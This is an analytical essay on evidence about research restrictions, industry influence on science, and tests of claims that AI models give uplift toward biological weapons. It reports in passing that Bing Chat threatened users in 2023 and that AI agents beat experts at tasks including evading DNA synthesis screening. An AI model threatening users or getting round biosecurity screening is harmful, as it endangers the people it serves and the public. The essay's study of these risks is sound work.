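Other funders can also replace what a government withholds. In response to the federal limits, California set aside $3 billion over ten years from 2004. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares California with a weighted mix of other states and estimates that it then produced 20 percent more stem-cell papers than it would have otherwise. The national recovery began before much of the state money had arrived, so that money can't explain its start.

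The US Congress tightened controls on who could possess dangerous pathogens after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Some scientists warned that the controls could hold back work on vaccines and treatments, according to *Pathogen Security*. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for this effect in published research on anthrax and Ebola. They found that the numbers of papers, authors and new authors pointed to growth after 2002, and that more organisations worked together. They had expected a few gatekeeper institutions to take over the field, but that did not happen.

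Dias and colleagues did find two signs of harm. Authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among researchers studying the comparison bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Each paper also cost two to five times as much in federal grants. For anthrax, the number of papers per $1 million fell from 17 to 3, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

The rise in cost per paper is weak evidence that the rules hindered research, because the government greatly increased biodefence funding at the same time. Suppose annual funding rises from $1 million to $10 million and output rises from 17 papers to 30. Papers per million dollars then fall from 17 to 3 even if the rules have no effect, since new laboratories take years to build and extra grants may go to weaker projects. A funding boom could also explain the turnover, by attracting scientists who publish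 once and move on. The study tests only how the rules affected research, not why they were adopted, and lobbying was clearly not the reason.

The evidence that lobbying led to restrictions on gun research is much stronger than the evidence of how those restrictions affected the research. In 1996, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association (NRA), Congress barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also took $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount the CDC had spent on firearms research the year before. Jay Dickey, the congressman who sponsored the restriction, wrote in The Washington Post in 2012 that he had been the NRA's point person in Congress. His account is close to smoking-gun evidence, in Collier's sense, that lobbying led to the restriction.

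Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, used the death rates of 30 leading causes of death to predict how much research funding and how many papers each would attract. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence research received $22 million, or 1.6 percent of the predicted $1.4 billion, and produced 1,738 papers, or 4.5 percent of the predicted 38,897.

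These figures can't isolate the effect of the restriction, because the data begin eight years after Congress acted. Research on falls received even less money relative to the deaths they caused, though no lobby campaigns against it, so funders may neglect injuries in general. A better test would compare CDC-funded research on guns with its research on car crashes, before and after 1996. The restriction did not forbid gun research outright, so much of any effect probably came from officials' fear of losing more money.

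### The projects suspended in 2025

NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025) implemented President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research. Grant holders had until 30 June to report any projects NIH had missed, according to the University of Maine.

By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The advocacy group Treatment Action Group (2025) counted at least 22 on tuberculosis (TB), 12 of which were suspended under a clause about making an agent resistant to treatment. Most of the TB projects used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system. A year later, when the new policy came out, NIH said 40 projects would stay suspended, about half of them on TB. It has since suspended at least several more. Some of the halted projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*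 (2026), a translation of a report in *Science*.

Accounts conflict over how so much TB research ended up on the list. Treatment Action Group cites Washington Post reporting that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen TB studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. NIH replied, in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff had "inappropriately" shortened the list and that Memoli had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

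Both accounts attribute the decision to a senior official who applied a broad definition, and neither mentions a campaign group. TB spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so people worried about pandemics had little reason to single it out. Critics of gain-of-function research had some access to NIH. Reason (2025) reported that Bryce Nickels of Biosafety Now reviewed drafts of the replacement policy as a contractor until NIH let him go in August 2025. But advising on a later policy is not evidence that he chose which grants to suspend. Outside influence may help explain Trump's order, but the decision to include TB seems to have been made inside the agency.

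Analysts could measure the suspensions' effect on research by comparing the suspended projects with the 172 other awards that Memoli flagged to the White House for possible suspension. NIH apparently chose both groups in the same review, so they should be fairly similar. The comparison works only if most of the 172 kept their funding. Staff departures and new grant applications would be the best early measures, because papers published in 2026 mostly report work from before the suspensions.

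Other funding cuts make this harder. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026), on the House Oversight Committee's website, reports that NIH had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, with infectious disease research among the areas hit hardest. The administration's separate dispute with Harvard may also have disrupted TB research, since Science News' *Funding chaos may unravel decades of biomedical research* describes large TB projects that depend on NIH money. A researcher would therefore have to match laboratories on the other funding they had lost.

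The numbers are also small. Suppose each laboratory publishes four papers a year, and the change in its output from one period to the next has a standard deviation of three papers. With 40 suspended projects and 172 others, the smallest drop that a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is

2.8 × 3 × √(1/40 + 1/172) ≈ 1.5 papers

or 37 percent of normal output. For the 22 TB projects alone it is 1.9 papers, or almost half.

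The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research would be even harder to study this way. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told reporters in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later let ten of them resume, which left eleven. Under the same assumptions and with an equal number of comparison projects, a study could reliably detect a drop in those projects' output only if they lost about two-thirds of it. Interviewing the scientists who worked on them might reveal more than counting their papers.

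Scientists who kept their grants may also avoid risky topics. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology, writing for 40 organisations, said it was alarmed by the suspensions (ASM 2025). A researcher who violates the 2026 policy can lose up to five years of federal funding. If the comparison laboratories become more cautious too, the study will underestimate the damage. Dias and colleagues could use *Klebsiella* for comparison because the earlier laws did not cover it, but the new policy covers every pathogen. Researchers could instead measure the gap between American and foreign work on TB, then subtract the same gap in a field such as cancer genetics.

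The policy is meant to stop some experiments, so a fall in output would not by itself show that it had failed. Outside experts could rate the danger of each project without knowing which ones NIH had suspended. If they rated the suspended TB projects as no more dangerous than the ones that continued, the suspensions would have held back research while improving safety very little.

### Industry ties

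Even without government restrictions, companies can influence research by funding it, sharing data or employing the scientists. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, collaboration or employment that linked any author to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

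| Evidence of a tie to one of the companies | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| An author lists a company as employer | 8% |
| A competing-interests statement mentions a tie | 13% |
| Any sign of a tie in the article | 20% |
| Any tie, including those found in public records | 49% |

Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had at least one author with a tie that the journal's rules seemed to require them to disclose. That is good evidence that disclosure doesn't work in this field. Only 21 percent of the authors had a tie, but at that rate an article with three unrelated authors has an even chance of including at least one who does. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration.

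Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80 percent of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This figure is shakier, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published. On the other hand, public records revealed only 14 percent of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs, so the searches probably missed many ties. (The researchers disclose a few links of their own, including a small Meta grant in 2018 that named one of them as senior personnel.)

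Natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, is the field closest to today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers and found that 27.65 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation. In 2024, more than one in three did. They call every such affiliation a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. The affiliations are printed on the papers, so the figure does not measure concealment, and it leaves out academics who receive company money but have no company affiliation. The field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts at its conferences.

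Companies also help fund many conferences. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) found sponsors at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Sponsorship grew sharply in machine learning and computer vision from 2015, but not in the theory of computation. That could mean money steers research toward commercial topics, or just that companies sponsor conferences where they can recruit.

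### Why ties do not prove bias

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies wanted attention on users' mistakes instead of on their own products. The researchers say they can't tell whether companies changed what scientists studied or funded scientists who already studied what the companies liked. If companies only choose sympathetic scientists, the money doesn't bias any individual, but it may still tilt the field as a whole toward the companies' interests.

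A test for bias has to compare findings on the same question, as medical researchers have done for years. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review in which company-sponsored drug studies tended to favour the sponsors' products. They also cite a study of nutrition in which research fully funded by industry was about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as research without industry funding.

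Suppose that 75 percent of social media studies with industry ties find that a ranking algorithm does little harm, compared with 50 percent of independent ones. The gap might reflect bias, or the studies with industry ties might be more accurate, because scientists who work with a company often have better data. An independent team could test this by analysing the same data and seeing whether it gets the same answer. People who don't know who paid for a study should also judge whether its conclusion is favourable.

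Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following individual scientists before and after they join a company, which is another use of difference-in-differences. If scientists' findings became more favourable after a company hired or funded them, while those of similar scientists did not, the tie would be a likely cause. This would be stronger evidence than any count of affiliations.

### Papers that companies hold back

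Comparing published findings misses papers that were never published. In December 2020 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru left Google after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored relevant research. The same month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and told some authors to "strike a positive tone". Google's stated reason for blocking Gebru's paper was its quality, but concern about quality does not easily explain the instruction about tone.

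In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that current and former Google DeepMind researchers had complained about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and said it had become harder to publish work that made Google's Gemini model look bad. The company had also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

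OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025, when WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research, which covers disruption as well as benefits.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed people who may have resented a rejection. The companies' replies were mostly general and did not settle what happened to particular papers. A company that spends billions on a model also has a legitimate reason to keep its methods from competitors, which would explain a six-month embargo on technical papers. It would not explain blocking a paper about a rival's weaknesses, and neither would the idea that Google only suppresses bad news about itself.

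Researchers could use internal review records to distinguish these motives. Outside readers would rate each submitted paper for quality, for commercial secrets and for how bad it made the company look, without knowing what the company had decided. If reviewers were only protecting secrets and quality, they would approve embarrassing papers as quickly as flattering ones with the same ratings on those two measures. If embarrassing papers waited much longer, the companies' explanations would be hard to believe.

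Even those records would not include papers that nobody wrote. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, but they don't claim that anyone at Microsoft drafted one that was then blocked.

When a company blocks a paper, the public loses less if somebody else can do the work. Gebru's paper came out in 2021 anyway, with co-authors from outside Google, and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Outsiders can also look for flaws in a model that is on sale, but not in one that the company hasn't released. If the company blocks a paper about an unreleased model, there may be no public evidence of what the model can do.

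## Testing the bioweapon risk claims behind proposed restrictions

People who want to restrict AI models or biological research usually argue that the models or the research could help cause a pandemic. The June 2026 letter supporting mandatory DNA screening, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints in full, makes four such claims that researchers could in principle test.

| Claim in the letter | Test that bears on it | Evidence so far |
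|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures | Knowledge exams | Strong |
| AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons | Planning exercises and randomised laboratory trials | Mixed |
| Screening is among the best understood and least disruptive safeguards | Counts of the dangerous and harmless orders that screening software flags | Thin |
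| Knowing that orders are traceable deters misuse | None that is practical, because attacks are too rare | Almost none |

The letter describes the loss of knowledge barriers only as a real possibility, which is more careful than some of the coverage. The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, turned an exam result into a claim about teaching that the letter doesn't make.

### What to compare AI with

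Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. Almost everyone has a search engine, so an experiment needs a control group with ordinary internet access:

uplift = success rate with AI and the internet − success rate with the internet alone

Suppose 30 percent of novices finish a task with a chatbot. The uplift is 25 percentage points if 5 percent finish it with only a search engine, but 2 points if 28 percent do. A study without that comparison group would report 30 percent in both cases. Some researchers instead give uplift as a ratio, so a rise from one in a million to five in a million becomes a fivefold increase, which can sound enormous.

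The right comparison also depends on the decision. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning trial that compared the company's Beam model with another AI model, Kimi K3. That comparison helps show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger when Kimi K3 is already available. But if both models gave novices a lot of help, the trial would find no difference between them, so a legislator deciding whether to regulate such models at all needs the comparison with internet search.

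### Exams

The letter's claim about virologists matches a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 exam on practical problems in virology laboratories from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and others. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model at the time outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

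The scoring makes the experts look less knowledgeable than they are. Each question lists several statements, and a person has to pick out all the correct ones to score. A virologist who judges each of six statements correctly 78 percent of the time gets the whole question right only 23 percent of the time (0.78⁶). The experts averaged 22 percent. Novices with AI averaged 28 percent, which would take 81 percent accuracy on each statement. The novices beat the experts by only a small margin, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

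The bigger gap was between novices with AI, who averaged just over 17 percent accuracy, and novices without it, who averaged about 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested both groups on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy rose roughly 3.4 times. Only ten people took the written tests, and some participants had experience in evaluating language models, so they may have used AI better than most novices would.

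In one virology task, the researchers gave the key scientific paper to novices with and without AI. Those with AI scored 53 percent and those without it 58 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that much of AI's benefit came from finding information, although the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models' safeguards hardly hindered novices, because 89.6 percent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them. But this doesn't show that the novices defeated the safeguards. The virology exam leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so even a model with good safeguards might answer its questions.

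Exam scores from different developers may not be comparable either. Reflection tested Beam on only 107 of the virology exam's 279 questions, because the others require images.

### Planning exercises

Two studies from January 2024 tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack, and both included an internet-only group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at RAND that used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams worked for up to seven weeks, and eight experts then rated how feasible their plans were. The plans made with a language model were not rated significantly more feasible.

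This is weak evidence that AI gave no help. With four teams on one side and eight on the other, the smallest effect that the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting was about

2.8 × √(1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 1.7 standard deviations

The average team with AI would have had to do better than about 95 percent of teams without it. Walsh (2024) also points out that RAND moved from a finding about plans to a claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. One extra team, experienced with language models but not with biology, scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. Mouton and colleagues took this as a sign that a team's members mattered more than its access to AI. It could equally mean that AI helps people who know how to use it, but one team is too few to tell.

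OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. On a ten-point scale, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25. OpenAI did not count these gains as statistically significant because it corrected for testing several outcomes. Walsh notes that the result would have been significant without the correction.

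Such corrections are normal because a researcher who tests ten useless drugs at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of finding that at least one "works". But a correction also makes real effects easier to miss, and in a safety study a missed danger may be worse than a false alarm. A company would also rather miss a danger in its own product than raise a false alarm about it. OpenAI should have given the corrected and uncorrected results equal prominence. Its scoring may also have hidden some uplift, since participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps they got right.

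Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and developers' newer planning trials have found more uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its 2025 decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists, who scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable.

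### The laboratory trial

Carrying out a laboratory procedure takes skills that writing a plan for it does not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest randomised trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The developers' safety filters on the models were off.

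Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed three core tasks.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virology experts.

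| Share completing the core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

AI therefore did not significantly increase success, but very few people finished. If two more people with AI had done so, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

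The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same model gives a figure of 1.32 for completing all three tasks, not the almost threefold uplift that cubing 1.42 would suggest.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people appear at every step, and a group that leads at one step will probably lead at the next.

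A null result with an interval this wide doesn't prove that the models were safe. The trial also left out several parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps. AI could be less dangerous than the trial suggests if it can't help with those parts, or more dangerous if it can. The participants may also have used AI badly, since 40 percent of those who had it never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

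The trial is better evidence against large claims. The upper limit of its interval is 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that mid-2025 models made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory work. The trial tested only novices, so a claim about trained biologists could still be true. It also has no bearing on the danger of gain-of-function research, which experts carry out. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but no one seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with experts.

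There also seems to be no published laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models. Reflection says its own are at an early stage. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an essay by one of the trial's senior authors that explains part of the delay. A trial takes many weeks, while a company may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running. The essay puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and the virology exam's at about $0.4 million. It proposes running trials twice a year to check what the exams seem to show.

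### How the trial changed risk estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, either deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

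That is a reasonable response to a trial that surprised most of them but measured only one part of the risk. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without.

The virologists' predictions of how many novices would succeed were the least accurate, with a median of 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without it. But those figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians of 16 and 8 percent imply that it would double. The virologists apparently overestimated novices' abilities more than they overestimated how much AI would help. People who quote an expert's fear of AI-assisted amateurs should therefore ask how well the expert thinks amateurs would do without AI.

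### Tests of screening software

A useful test of screening software has to measure both how many dangerous orders it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its software flags 90 percent of dangerous orders and 1 percent of harmless ones. It will catch nine dangerous orders and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Whether that counts as "least disruptive" depends on how long each false alarm takes to resolve. The letter gives no figures for either kind of error.

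There is some evidence that today's screening software needs to improve. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on computer tasks that included evading synthesis screening. This doesn't show that a novice could get a dangerous order delivered, because sellers also check customers. Even after delivery, the buyer would need laboratory skills. The random tests of sellers proposed in S. 3741 would provide better evidence because they would cover the whole process, including how staff handle flagged orders.

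### Who paid for the evidence

Three organisations with different interests funded Hong and colleagues' trial: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers support; Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing biological catastrophes; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from six large technology companies helped with design and operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, which is a weakness. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so neither funder could have got them to switch quietly to a more convenient outcome.

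SecureBio helped run Zhang and colleagues' study with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers. Some of SecureBio's researchers had also helped write the virology exam. As a biosecurity group, SecureBio has an interest in showing that biosecurity matters, just as OpenAI had an interest in showing that GPT-4 was safe.

Results sometimes go against the interests of those who fund or run the tests. RAND had large grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, but its exercise found no significant uplift. Anthropic's planning trials gave it reasons to restrict its own product, though they may also have made the product sound powerful.

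A harder problem, according to Walsh, is that studies by AI companies will always appear to have a conflict of interest, but outside researchers often can't get access to unreleased or modified models. Pre-registration and outside scoring would help more than banning company funding, because they limit any funder's influence on the results.

### How much proof a restriction needs

Critics of restrictions argue that policy papers have treated weak evidence as proof. They often point to a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Hong and colleagues cite it as a source of the belief that AI could help people acquire complex laboratory skills. The exercise had no group that used only the internet, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots added. That comparison matters because Mouton and colleagues found that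 their models' worrying answers mostly matched information already on the internet.

The critics are right about that exercise, but their wider complaint is less fair than it used to be. Martin Casado wrote in December 2024 that the discussion of AI's marginal risks was still mostly "research questions and hypotheticals". By then, RAND and OpenAI had both published studies comparing AI assistance with internet access alone. Their results supported his scepticism, but the larger effects in later planning trials do not.

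In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Kapoor could still sign the June letter without contradicting himself, because the letter says support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for proof is itself a choice, and can be a bad one when harm arrives without warning. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded. They argue that a lack of evidence may justify postponing rules that limit what developers may do. But they see it as a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as duties to assess risks and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

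This is a good argument for reporting duties, but it doesn't justify every restriction safety groups want. DNA screening combines both kinds of rule, because keeping records produces information and refusing orders limits what people can buy. The 2026 ban on funding certain pathogen experiments clearly limits what scientists may do, so by Casper and colleagues' reasoning, weak evidence is a better argument against the ban than against reporting duties.

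The evidence needed to justify a rule should also depend on the rule's cost. If a very large outbreak would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. A rule that prevented 5 percent of that loss would be worth $100 million a year, even if nobody could prove that it had stopped an attack. A rule that cost $1 billion a year would have to prevent half of such outbreaks to break even.

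These figures illustrate how to set an evidence standard but can't determine what it should be. In the first survey, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, so the same rule would be worth between $2.5 million and $500 million a year. The estimates also include laboratory accidents, which DNA screening would do little to prevent.

METR concludes that because trials are slow and safeguards take months to develop, companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. That is sensible for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards later. But a company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it should have stronger evidence before release.

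### The claim that rules would cripple innovation

Opponents of restrictions often demand a standard of evidence that their own predictions don't meet. In the letter urging Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues objected to the bill's emphasis on hypothetical risks, but their own warning that it could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness was also hypothetical. So is CCIA's forecast that preemption would save $600 billion.

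The word "cripple" implies a large effect, which even a small study should detect. A researcher could compare developers just above a law's size threshold with those just below it, and check whether the larger ones released fewer models or moved staff elsewhere after the law took effect. Large developers have kept releasing models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is evidence against the strongest predictions about that law, but only weak evidence about stricter laws.

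Some restrictions hold research back, as American stem-cell scientists found for several years after 2001. Supporters of AI rules should therefore measure the drawbacks of those rules too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register their models "practically negligible", but they offer no estimate of it. They also answer the complaint that their proposals are too burdensome by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to the most demanding ones, but those commitments are weak evidence of how burdensome the proposals would be for a smaller company.

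A mandatory laboratory trial would probably cost a developer more through delay than through the trial itself. A trial like Active Site's, at $1.9 million, would add about 2 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. Waiting at least eight weeks for the results could cost the developer much more if a rival released a similar model first.

Safeguards inside AI models also hinder scientists when they make the models refuse harmless questions. In its essay, METR expects developers to reduce these refusals with practice. Developers could measure their progress by asking a model the same ordinary research questions before and after adding a safeguard. They would also need to report how many dangerous requests the safeguard stopped, because a filter that blocks nothing would never refuse a harmless question.
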